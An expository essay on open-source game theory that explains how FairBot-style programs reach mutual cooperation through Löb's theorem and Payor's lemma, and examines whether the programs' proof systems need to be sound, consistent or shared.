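# Does mutual cooperation through source-code reading require sound proof systems?

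## The game, the programs and what a proof system is

Open-source game theory is the study of games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. Its best-known result is that two programs can both cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if each one cooperates when it finds a mathematical proof that the other will. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) is the standard account. The result has two parts, that both programs cooperate and that no defector can take advantage of them. Whether the programs' proof systems need to be sound, meaning that they prove only truths, depends on which part is meant.

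### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each pick C (cooperate) or D (defect) without seeing the other's pick. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating if the other player defects. So defecting is better whatever the other player does, and two players who both see this get 1 each when they could have had 2 each.

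In the source-code version, the players submit programs instead of moves. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs C or D, and the payoffs stay the same. The argument for defection no longer holds in this version. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player's choice of program can now affect what the opponent does, because the opponent's program reads it before choosing a move. Below, X(Y) = C means that program X outputs C when run on the source code of program Y.

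The two simplest programs ignore their input:

```
CooperateBot(X):
    return C

DefectBot(X):
    return D
```

Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is an exact copy of its own and otherwise defects. This is fragile because, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*, such a program defects against a functionally identical one that is formatted differently or written in a different programming language.

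FairBot looks at what the opponent does and not at how its author wrote it:

```
FairBot(X):
    if the checker accepts some text as a proof of "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot's code mentions FairBot. This apparent circularity is harmless because a standard trick called quining lets a program contain a complete description of its own text.

The search is a bigger problem. There are infinitely many texts to try, so a program that tried them all would never finish if no proof existed. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, avoid this by letting their agents consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a proof exists. A runnable program has to stop searching at some point, so it needs a proof budget, which is the maximum length, in symbols, of the proofs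 it searches. Most of the theory concerns the unbounded FairBot, which is much easier to reason about.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because there is a short proof that CooperateBot outputs C. The outcome between two FairBots is not obvious, because each cooperates exactly when there is a proof that the other does, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem to fit that description. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that they cooperate.

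### Proof systems and checkers

A proof system is a set of axioms and rules together with a mechanical test of whether a text is a valid proof. A proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The checker is the part of an agent's code that carries out the test. It takes a text and a sentence, checks each line of the text, and accepts if every line is valid and the last line is the given sentence.

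The checker does not test whether any statement is true, so it still accepts proofs that use a false axiom.

The usual example of a proof system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. It has a handful of axioms for counting, adding and multiplying, plus induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them. For their programs, Duclaux and colleagues use PA with two added constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one of these constants is 0 and the other is 1. They measure the length of a proof by counting its symbols.

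### Why arithmetic can talk about programs

PA has no vocabulary for programs or proofs, only for numbers. Gödel's way round this was to give every formula and every proof a code number, by a method mechanical enough that one can always get from the text to the number and back. The same works for programs. A run of a program that halts is a finite sequence of machine states, so one number can code the whole run. Whether a number h codes a complete run of X on input Y ending in output C is then a matter of finite calculation: does the sequence start in the right state, does each state lead to the next, and does the last one output C? So "X(Y) = C" turns into a sentence of arithmetic:

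*There is a number h that codes a run of X on Y ending in output C.*

Arithmetic can express provability in the same way. For a sentence φ, □φ is the arithmetical version of "some number codes a proof of φ". A subscript names the proof system where it matters, as in □_S φ. Without a subscript, the system here is PA.

□φ is a sentence in the language of PA and can appear as a line in a proof, whereas PA ⊢ φ is a statement about PA, that a proof of φ exists. If FairBot's checker is a checker for PA, then "FairBot(X) = C" is equivalent to a sentence of the first kind, □[X(FairBot) = C].

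Both sentences above have the form "some number passes this finite test", so each is true exactly when a search for such a number succeeds. Logicians call such sentences Σ1. Another example is the negation of Goldbach's conjecture, "some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes".

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because some number passes the test and a proof can name that number and write out the calculation. Even Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker system with no induction, is strong enough for this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. So if X halts and outputs C on reading FairBot, PA proves that it does, and FairBot cooperates in return.

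When a Σ1 sentence is false, every number fails the test. PA can prove this for any particular number, but to refute the sentence it needs one finite proof that covers all of them at once, and such a proof may not exist. Two false sentences about the programs above show both possibilities:

- *DefectBot(FairBot) = C.* PA refutes this one. DefectBot halts with output D, which is a true Σ1 sentence and so provable, and a program has only one output.
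- *FairBot(DefectBot) = C.* PA does not refute this one, if PA is consistent. It amounts to □[DefectBot(FairBot) = C], and refuting it would mean proving that PA contains no proof of a certain falsehood.

The reason PA cannot do the latter is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Consistency and Gödel's second theorem

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent system is useless because ordinary logic lets it prove every sentence from the contradiction. If ⊥ stands for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, the arithmetic sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. This sentence is usually called Con(PA).

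Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system with a mechanical test for proofs and enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. PA has both, so if it is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA).

Gödel's theorem has a consequence that matters more for these programs than its usual statement does. If PA is consistent, there is no sentence φ for which PA proves ¬□φ, the statement that PA does not prove φ. This is because an inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, including φ, and PA can prove this. A proof in PA of ¬□φ would therefore give a proof of ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Proving ¬□φ is different from not proving φ and from proving ¬φ, both of which PA does for many φ.

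The theorem also depends on how provability is defined, because two definitions can pick out the same theorems and still differ in what the system can prove about each definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from J. Barkley Rosser, who defined provability so that a proof counts only if no proof of the sentence's negation has a smaller code number. For a consistent system, this definition picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one, yet the system proves its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense.

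A stronger system can prove statements that PA cannot. PA+1 is PA plus Con(PA), the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up to PA+n. PA+0 is another name for PA. Each system proves that the ones below it are consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

PA+1 is already enough to refute "FairBot(DefectBot) = C". FairBot outputs C here only if PA proves that DefectBot outputs C. But PA proves that DefectBot outputs D, so it would have to be inconsistent to prove C as well, and PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent. This is why PrudentBot, a FairBot that also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, looks for that second proof in PA+1.

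### Three strengths of trust

One can also add the opposite axiom, that PA is inconsistent, to get PA+¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but the new system is still consistent. If it were inconsistent, PA could derive a contradiction from ¬Con(PA) and so prove Con(PA), which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

A system can have a false axiom and still be consistent. PA+¬Con(PA), for example, proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. It also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not code such a proof. No contradiction follows, because the system does not prove of any particular number that it does code one. But it proves that a search for such a proof succeeds, when the search actually runs forever. It also proves □φ for every sentence φ, since a contradiction in PA would make every sentence provable in PA.

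Σ1-soundness is a stronger reason to trust a proof system than consistency. A system is Σ1-sound if it never falsely proves that some search succeeds or that some program halts with a given output. PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent but not Σ1-sound.

The strongest of the three is soundness without qualification, which means that all the sentences the system proves about the natural numbers are true, whatever their form. Nearly everyone believes that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers. If they are, PA is sound, because its rules derive only truths from truths. Every PA+n is then sound too, because each system in the sequence adds a true axiom to the one before it.

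An example of a system that is Σ1-sound but not sound takes a little more work. Let U be PA plus the false axiom "PA is not Σ1-sound". U is obviously unsound. But it proves no false Σ1 sentence, and Gödel's second theorem shows why:

1. Suppose U did prove a false Σ1 sentence σ. Then PA plus the true sentence ¬σ would prove that PA is Σ1-sound, since otherwise σ would follow.
2. If PA is Σ1-sound and σ is false, PA does not prove σ. That is the same as saying that PA plus ¬σ is consistent.
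3. So PA plus ¬σ would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. But all its axioms are true, so it cannot be.

U proves the false claim that there is some search which never succeeds although PA proves that it does. The word "never" makes this claim more complicated than a Σ1 claim. U proves nothing false about whether a particular program halts and outputs C.

Assuming that PA is sound, the examples line up as follows.

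| System | Consistent | Σ1-sound | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on | yes | yes | yes |
| U: PA plus "PA is not Σ1-sound" | yes | yes | no |
| PA+¬Con(PA) | yes | no | no |
| PA plus "0 = 1" | no | no | no |

A FairBot could use any of these proof systems, including the last, because each has a mechanical test for whether something is a proof.

### Two questions about a pair of programs

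Given two programs and their proof systems, one can ask whether both cooperate and whether a defector can exploit either of them. A program is exploited if it cooperates while its opponent defects, so it gets 0 and the opponent gets 3. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent can exploit it.

Whether a program can achieve mutual cooperation and whether it can be exploited are separate questions. Two CooperateBots cooperate with each other, but DefectBot exploits either of them. No program can exploit DefectBot, yet two DefectBots get 1 each. FairBot seems to do well on both counts, but the published arguments for the two results rest on different assumptions. Barasz and colleagues assume that PA is sound when they argue that FairBot is unexploitable. Levine makes the same claim assuming only that PA proves nothing false about the outputs of the programs in question.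 Neither makes such an assumption for the theorem that PA proves FairBot cooperates with itself.

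## How the proof of mutual cooperation works and what it assumes

The proof that two FairBots cooperate is short because Löb's theorem does most of the work. For PA, the theorem is:

*If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.*

Löb's theorem also holds for any other proof system that contains PA's axioms. Its assumption, that PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", is stronger than it looks. By the theorem, PA proves this implication only for sentences that it proves anyway, although anyone who believes that PA is sound accepts it for every φ.

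### Löb's theorem, line by line

The proof needs three facts about □, known as the provability conditions.

1. **Theorems are provably provable.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. This is because □φ is then a true Σ1 sentence, and PA proves all of those.
2. **□ distributes over implication.** PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Given a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ, one can write them one after the other and add χ as a last line.
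3. **Whatever is provable is provably provable, and PA proves this.** PA proves □φ → □□φ. Condition 1 only applies to a φ that PA does prove, whereas this is a single implication that PA proves for every φ, including false ones. To get it, one has to carry out inside PA the argument that PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, which takes induction.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. The technique that lets a program contain its own source code also gives, for any sentence φ, a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In English, ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

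Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then each of these lines is a theorem of PA:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the equivalence that defines ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by condition 1 applied to line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by condition 2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by condition 2 again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by condition 3.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □ψ → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. ψ, because line 8 is the other side of the equivalence.
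10. □ψ, by condition 1 applied to line 9.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for every φ. The assumption is needed only for line 7, "if φ is provable, then φ", which PA can't prove for most sentences. If ψ used "true" in place of "provable", line 7 would become "if φ is true, then φ", which holds for every φ. The result would be Curry's paradox, an argument that seems to prove any sentence.

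⊥ is one of the sentences P for which PA can't prove □P → P. The implication □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write Con(PA), so for ⊥, Löb's theorem amounts to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The eleven lines don't require PA to be sound, or even consistent. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, including φ, so the theorem would still hold. The proof does depend on how □ describes provability. Under Rosser's definition, PA proves its own "consistency" in his sense. A consistent PA couldn't do this if all three conditions held, so at least one of them fails for his definition.

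### The proof for two FairBots

Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce his proof. If both players are exact copies, the proof only has to consider one sentence, "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes this sentence true if PA proves it, and PA can verify that. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the sentence, so both players cooperate.

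It's easier to see what the argument relies on if the two programs have different code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Both programs use PA. The proof has five lines, and PA proves each of them:

1. (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A)
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B)
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B)
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B)
5. A ∧ B

**Line 1** is the only line about the programs. FairBot 2 returns C if its checker accepts a proof of A, so □A → B, and likewise □B → A for FairBot 1. For PA to prove this, □ has to describe the checkers that the two programs contain. The search also has to find a proof whenever one exists, which a program can do without an oracle by trying every text in turn. A program with a proof budget may stop too early. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for that case. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues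 have formalised proof-based cooperation in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

FairBot cooperates *if* there is a proof and *only if* there is a proof. Its protection against defectors comes entirely from the "only if", but the five-line proof uses only the "if", in line 1. The proof therefore also works if CooperateBot replaces FairBot 2, because CooperateBot always returns C and so returns C if there is a proof of A.

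**Line 2** follows from line 1 by ordinary logic.

Barasz and colleagues label line 3 of their proof a "tautology", but deriving it also requires the first two provability conditions. The tautology is (A ∧ B) → A. By condition 1, it is provably provable, and condition 2 then gives □(A ∧ B) → □A. The same steps give □(A ∧ B) → □B.

**Line 4** combines lines 2 and 3 and assumes nothing new.

**Line 5** is Löb's theorem applied to line 4. This is where the self-referential sentence and condition 3 come in.

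No line of the proof assumes that PA is sound or consistent. For example, two FairBots cooperate even if both use PA+¬Con(PA), which is unsound because ¬Con(PA) is false. This system contains all of PA, its provability predicate meets the three conditions, and the five lines remain valid with its □ in place of PA's. The two programs also cooperate if both use PA plus "0 = 1", but they would then cooperate with DefectBot too.

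### Why line 4 is not self-trust

Line 4 reads "if PA proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate". This looks like PA proving its own soundness, at least for one sentence, and is probably the main reason to suspect that the argument needs a sound proof system.

The sentence "if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot, then DefectBot cooperates with FairBot" has the same form. If PA is consistent, this sentence is true, because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove the sentence. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved the sentence, it would prove that "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot" is unprovable in PA. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA.

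As Levine points out, the assumption in Löb's theorem concerns what PA can prove about itself, not what people believe about PA from outside. Someone who is certain that PA is sound will accept the DefectBot implication as true, but PA still won't prove it.

PA proves line 4 for a different reason. FairBots act on proofs, so if there is a proof that both cooperate, each program's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, and each returns C. Similarly, if train drivers follow a timetable, a train listed for nine leaves at nine, no matter how good the timetable's writers are at predicting trains.

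The terms used in this literature can make the difference easy to miss. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) calls □x → x "reliability" and □(□x → x) "trust", which makes □x → x sound like a judgment about the proof system. One commenter there prefers to call □x → x "hope", because it reflects a willingness to bring x about once x is believed, but adds that this willingness is a harmful kind of fatalism when x is bad.

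The fatalistic version is a program that defects if its checker accepts a proof that the opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. If A and B now mean that the two programs *defect*, the same five lines prove that two such programs defect against each other.

This also explains why FairBots don't defect against each other, even though mutual defection seemed to fit their definition equally well. They cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and defect otherwise. Löb's theorem produces proofs that something is provable, but it has no counterpart for unprovability, since a consistent PA never proves that anything is unprovable. Barasz and colleagues attribute this to FairBot's "positive criterion for action".

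### From the proof to the moves

Line 5 establishes that PA proves A ∧ B. We could then conclude that A ∧ B is true by assuming that PA is sound. Σ1-soundness would be enough, since A and B are claims about what programs output.

In general, some assumption of this kind is necessary, because a proof that a program outputs C doesn't by itself guarantee that it does. For example, PA+¬Con(PA) proves □φ for every φ, so it proves that an ordinary FairBot, one that uses PA, cooperates with DefectBot. If PA is consistent, FairBot defects and the theorem is false.

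For the two FairBots, there is a way to finish that doesn't rely on soundness:

1. PA proves A ∧ B, so some text is a valid proof of it.
2. Adding one line to that text gives a valid proof of B.
3. FairBot 1 searches for a text that its checker accepts as a proof of B, so it finds one and returns C.
4. Adding a different line gives a proof of A, so FairBot 2 also returns C.

The argument relies on the text of the proof existing and passing the checker, and it would be the same if the text used a false axiom. In principle, one could write out the whole proof, run it through both checkers and confirm that both accept it. The only remaining assumption is that the checkers and the programs run as written.

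### Proofs about one's own actions

The proof of A ∧ B covers FairBot 1's own move as well as its opponent's. So when FairBot 1 cooperates, its own proof system already proves that it will. This is harmless for FairBot but causes serious problems for some other agents.

The problem affects agents that choose by comparing the provable consequences of their actions. Slepnev formalized such an agent as a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of choice for agents whose surroundings may depend on their decision algorithm's output. For each available action, the agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take this action, my payoff is u". It then takes the action with the highest u.

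These sentences use the "if" of logic, so each is true whenever its first part is false. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, it also proves that if the agent takes it, the payoff is 0, or a million, or any other number. Such proofs are called spurious.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives the standard example. An agent can take 5 or take 10, its payoff is whatever it takes, and it can read all the relevant source code. It should take 10. But let F be the sentence "the agent takes 5", and consider the following argument:

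1. Suppose PA proves F. The agent takes only one of the two, so PA also proves that it does not take 10.
2. Then PA proves "if the agent takes 10, its payoff is 0", because the first part is false.
3. The agent finds this proof, and it also finds the correct proof that taking 5 pays 5. It compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.
4. Steps 1 to 3 can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □F → F.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F, and the agent takes 5.

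Step 3 also requires PA to prove something about the order in which the agent searches, because the agent has to find the proof of "taking 10 pays 0" before the proof that taking 10 pays 10. As Benson-Tilsen notes, PA can't prove such a fact about search order for every agent and every action, because the same reasoning would then prove that the agent takes 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (posted as cousin_it, 2012) gives an example that does not depend on search order. A separate program gives the agent a proof, and if the agent finds that it is a valid proof that some action is best, it takes that action. Action 1 gives a payoff of 5 and any other action gives 10. The program searches for a proof of the sentence X, "if the agent takes action 1 the payoff is 5, and if it does not the payoff is at most 5". If X has a proof,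 the program finds it, the agent accepts it and takes action 1, and the payoff is 5, which makes both halves of X true. PA can therefore prove that X is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The agent gets 5 rather than 10 because it accepts a valid proof that 5 is the best it can get.

This could also happen by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it returns the 10. The genuine proof that another action is better must include that calculation, which makes it longer, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay about the same length. An agent that starts with actions likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious proof first.

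A sound proof system doesn't prevent any of this. The agent in Benson-Tilsen's example takes 5 even if PA is sound. The sentence "If the agent takes 10, its payoff is 0" is true because the agent doesn't take 10. The mistake is to treat it as a prediction of what would happen if the agent took 10.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a patch called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing actions, the agent searches for proofs that it does not take some action, and immediately takes that action if it finds one. Soundness matters for the patch, at least in Benson-Tilsen's argument. If PA is sound, it can't prove that the agent doesn't take an action, because the agent would then take it and make the conclusion false. So the agent never bases a comparison on an action that it provably doesn't take. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, this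 is the only search strategy that guarantees the best outcome. He doesn't much like the result, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the patch.

FairBot avoids the problem because it searches for a proof of a single sentence, "the opponent cooperates with me", instead of comparing actions. This sentence has no "if I cooperate" condition, so it can't be true merely because that condition is false. A proof about FairBot's own move doesn't affect its choice, because its code doesn't search for one.

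### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a result that can replace Löb's theorem for agents with a slightly different rule. Critch published it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023):

*If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.*

The whole proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by conditions 1 and 2 applied to line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
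4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by condition 1 applied to line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof doesn't use condition 3, □φ → □□φ, or a sentence like ψ. Critch counts about 6 lines for this proof of group cooperation, and about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the narrow sense that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy. As in line 4 of the FairBot proof, the trust is in the group's behaviour.

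The lemma has a shorter proof than Löb's theorem, but it assumes more. Payor's assumption yields line 4, which is the assumption of Löb's theorem, using only conditions 1 and 2. Going the other way, from □x → x to □(□x → x) → x, requires Löb's theorem itself, as *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out. So the lemma doesn't remove condition 3 from the proof about ordinary FairBots, whose code only provides □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). To avoid condition 3, the agents have to follow a rule that provides the stronger assumption directly.

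In return, the lemma applies more widely. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) notes that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, meaning every logic where □ obeys conditions 1 and 2. It may therefore be usable in settings where □ stands for something other than provability, such as high probability, and where Löb's theorem fails.

### Several agents, each with its own proof system

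Critch's main use for the lemma is a group of agents that don't share a proof system. Take three agents, and let E be the sentence "all three cooperate". Each agent has its own system that extends PA, and □₁, □₂ and □₃ express provability in the three systems. Let □_E φ mean that all three systems prove φ. Each agent follows the same rule with its own box, so for agent 1 the rule is:

*Cooperate if □₁(□_E E → E).*

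In words, agent 1 cooperates if its system proves that a proof of E in all three systems would be enough for everyone to cooperate. The proof that they all do is short:

1. If all three systems prove □_E E → E, then all three agents cooperate. This just puts the three rules together.
2. In symbols, line 1 is □_E(□_E E → E) → E.
3. So E, by Payor's lemma with □_E as the box.

The lemma applies because □_E meets the first two provability conditions. If PA proves φ, the three systems also prove it because they contain PA, and PA can verify this by writing out the three proofs. If all three systems prove both φ → χ and φ, they all prove χ. Commenters on the post discussed whether □_E corresponds to a proof system of its own. Critch answered that it does if the three systems each add finitely many axioms to PA, but that the theorem doesn't depend on it.

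For □_E, condition 3 is the claim that if all three systems prove φ, then each of them proves that all three do. The natural way to show this is for PA to prove that each system contains enough arithmetic to verify the others' proofs. Payor's lemma doesn't need condition 3, so the systems still have to contain PA, but PA doesn't have to prove that they do.

As with the FairBots, the agents actually cooperate whether or not their systems are sound. PA proves □_E E → E on the way to the conclusion, so all three systems prove it. Each agent's search therefore succeeds, and each agent cooperates.

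The rule brings back the kind of "if" statement that caused the spurious proofs. One commenter noticed that an agent which could prove that there is *no* proof of E would also prove □_E E → E, since its "if" part would be false, and would cooperate for no good reason. The reply was that this can't happen, because a system can't prove that a sentence is unprovable. That is true if all the agents share one consistent system, but not in general if their systems differ.

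Suppose agent 1 uses PA+1 and has a single opponent. Agent 1's rule lists PA as the opponent's system, but the opponent is really DefectBot. Then:

1. PA proves that E is false, because DefectBot defects.
2. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA does not prove E.
3. □_E E includes the claim that PA proves E, so PA+1 proves that □_E E is false.
4. PA+1 therefore proves □_E E → E, and agent 1 cooperates with DefectBot.

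Agent 1 gets exploited even though PA and PA+1 are both sound. Critch's theorem is unaffected, because it assumes that every agent in the group follows the rule. But the post also calls the result unexploitable group cooperation, which doesn't hold for every combination of proof systems.

### Other definitions of FairBot

For two players and a single proof system, Payor's idea gives an agent that is safer than the one in the last example. Let P be "this agent cooperates" and Q "its opponent cooperates". Then FairBot's rule is P ↔ □Q, and Payor's is:

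*P ↔ □(□P → Q)*

The agent cooperates exactly when it can prove that, if there is a proof that the agent cooperates, then the opponent cooperates. The comments on Critch's 2023 post explain the idea as examining how the opponent reasons while assuming that whenever the opponent checks whether the agent cooperates, the answer is yes. This stops the regress in which each player thinks about the other thinking about it.

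Two agents with this rule cooperate, and the proof doesn't even need Payor's lemma. The second agent's rule is Q ↔ □(□Q → P).

1. P → (□Q → P), which is a tautology.
2. □P → □(□Q → P), by conditions 1 and 2.
3. □P → Q, by the second agent's rule.
4. □(□P → Q), by condition 1 applied to line 3.
5. P, by the first agent's rule.

Swapping the letters in the same lines gives a proof of Q. Some people find this proof more satisfying than the argument from Löb's theorem. One commenter on Critch's post wants agents to cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it, and doesn't think the Löbian proof is a good model of that.

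Payor's agent is equivalent to FairBot, meaning that P holds if and only if □Q does. If □Q, then □(□P → Q), so P by the agent's rule. Conversely, P is equivalent to a sentence that begins with □, so condition 3 gives P → □P, and applying it again gives P → □□P. By the agent's rule, P also implies □(□P → Q), and condition 2 turns that into □□P → □Q. Together these give P → □Q.

So condition 3 is unnecessary for showing that two of these agents cooperate, but this argument uses it to show that such an agent cooperates *only* when there is a proof that its opponent does. Concluding from that proof that the opponent actually cooperates also requires assuming that the theory is sound, as the commenter who gave the argument explicitly states.

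*Is there only one FairBot*, a 2026 post, compares the definitions by Barasz and colleagues (P ↔ □Q), by Slepnev in an earlier post, and by Payor, and finds them equivalent. It substitutes □Q for P in the other two definitions and checks that the result is a theorem of provability logic, the logic of □ based on the three conditions and Löb's theorem. By a general result, a rule of this kind has only one solution. The same method works for an agent that cooperates exactly when it can prove that both players make the same move, P ↔ □(P ↔ Q). If Q is provable, this rule reduces to P ↔ □P, and P follows by Löb's theorem.

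Because FairBot kept turning up, the post conjectured that it is the only unexploitable agent that cooperates with itself, among agents that decide based only on the opponent's move against them. PrudentBot is outside this class because its decision also depends on what the opponent does against DefectBot.

A commenter who worked on the conjecture with the AI model Claude reported that it holds for rules in which no □ stands inside another. The unexploitable rules of that form come down to four:

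| The agent cooperates exactly when | Cooperates with itself |
|---|---|
| never | no |
| PA is inconsistent | no |
| PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and PA is consistent | no |
| PA proves that the opponent cooperates | yes |

The third agent is a FairBot with an added consistency check, which prevents it from cooperating with a copy of itself. To cooperate, it would need a proof in PA that the copy cooperates. Such a proof would also establish that PA is consistent, and PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

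The conjecture fails when one □ is inside another. The commenter's counterexample is P ↔ □□Q, an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem and is unexploitable if PA is sound, but it isn't equivalent to FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it defects against the new agent because the corresponding proof would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency.

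## Mutual cooperation when the two proof systems differ

The five-line proof has a single □ because both FairBots use the same proof system. Two programmers working separately would probably make different choices. One might use PA and the other PA+1, or they might use the same axioms but encode proofs as numbers differently.

Barasz and colleagues deal with this case in a remark after their theorem on FairBot. Two FairBots with different proof systems still cooperate if there is a third system, the base theory, that meets three conditions:

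- Löb's theorem holds for the base theory.
- Both agents' systems prove everything that the base theory proves.
- The base theory proves that they do.

Only the argument uses the base theory. Neither program searches for proofs in it, and the programmers don't have to agree on a base theory or even think of one.

### The proof with separate boxes

Let FairBot 1 use the system S₁ and FairBot 2 the system S₂, and call the base theory T. As before, A is "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B is "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". T proves each of these lines:

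1. (□₁B → A) ∧ (□₂A → B)
2. (□_T B → □₁B) ∧ (□_T A → □₂A)
3. (□_T B → A) ∧ (□_T A → B)
4. □_T(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B)
5. A ∧ B

Line 1 comes from the programs' code. FairBot 1 returns C if its checker accepts a proof of B in S₁, and FairBot 2 returns C if its checker accepts a proof of A in S₂.

Only line 2 is new. It applies the third condition to A and B: T proves that S₁ and S₂ can prove these sentences if T can.

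Line 3 combines the first two lines, which eliminates S₁ and S₂. The remaining steps are the same as for a single system, and line 5 is Löb's theorem for T.

Line 5 is a theorem of T, but neither program looks for proofs in T. By the second condition, S₁ and S₂ both prove everything that T proves. So S₁ proves B, and FairBot 1 finds a proof and returns C. S₂ proves A, so FairBot 2 also returns C.

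The argument therefore uses the inclusion twice, once as a theorem of T and once as a fact about the two systems. If T is Σ1-sound, the theorem is enough. T proves B, so it proves □_T B and, by line 2, □₁B. Since □₁B is a Σ1 sentence, it is true, and FairBot 1 finds a proof of B. The inclusion needs to be assumed separately as a fact only if T might prove that a proof search succeeds when it doesn't.

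The proof doesn't require S₁ or S₂ to be sound or consistent, or to agree with each other. They also don't have to satisfy the three provability conditions, because the proof applies those only to □_T.

In most of the examples below, PA is the base theory and both systems add axioms to it. PA can easily prove the inclusion, because a proof in PA stays valid when axioms are added. If the two checkers code proofs differently, PA also has to prove that one code can be converted into the other, which is routine.

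PA is probably much stronger than it needs to be. In *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, Visser (2026) prefers the base theory S¹₂ for Gödel's second theorem. Sam Buss designed S¹₂ to match polynomial-time computation, and Gödel's reasoning already works naturally in it.

Visser also points out that a system doesn't have to extend the base theory literally. Gödel's theorem applies to set theory, even though set theory has no symbols for addition and multiplication, because statements of arithmetic can be translated into its language and it proves the translations of the base theory's theorems. This weaker requirement is also enough for FairBots. One that uses set theory can search for a proof of the translation of B, and PA can verify that such a proof exists whenever PA proves B.

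### Two systems that contradict each other

Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA) playing against one that uses PA+1. The two systems have contradictory axioms about whether PA is consistent, but both contain PA, and PA can prove that they do. The two FairBots therefore cooperate, and the proof doesn't use the contradictory axioms.

For this particular pair there is also a shorter proof, which doesn't need Löb's theorem but does use the false axiom:

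1. PA+¬Con(PA) proves that PA is inconsistent. PA+1 contains PA, so PA+¬Con(PA) also proves that PA+1 is inconsistent and hence that PA+1 proves every sentence.
2. It follows, in PA+¬Con(PA), that the FairBot with PA+1 will find a proof that its opponent cooperates, and so will cooperate.
3. The FairBot with PA+¬Con(PA) finds this argument and cooperates.
4. Step 3 is a true statement about a search that succeeds, so PA proves it, and so does PA+1.
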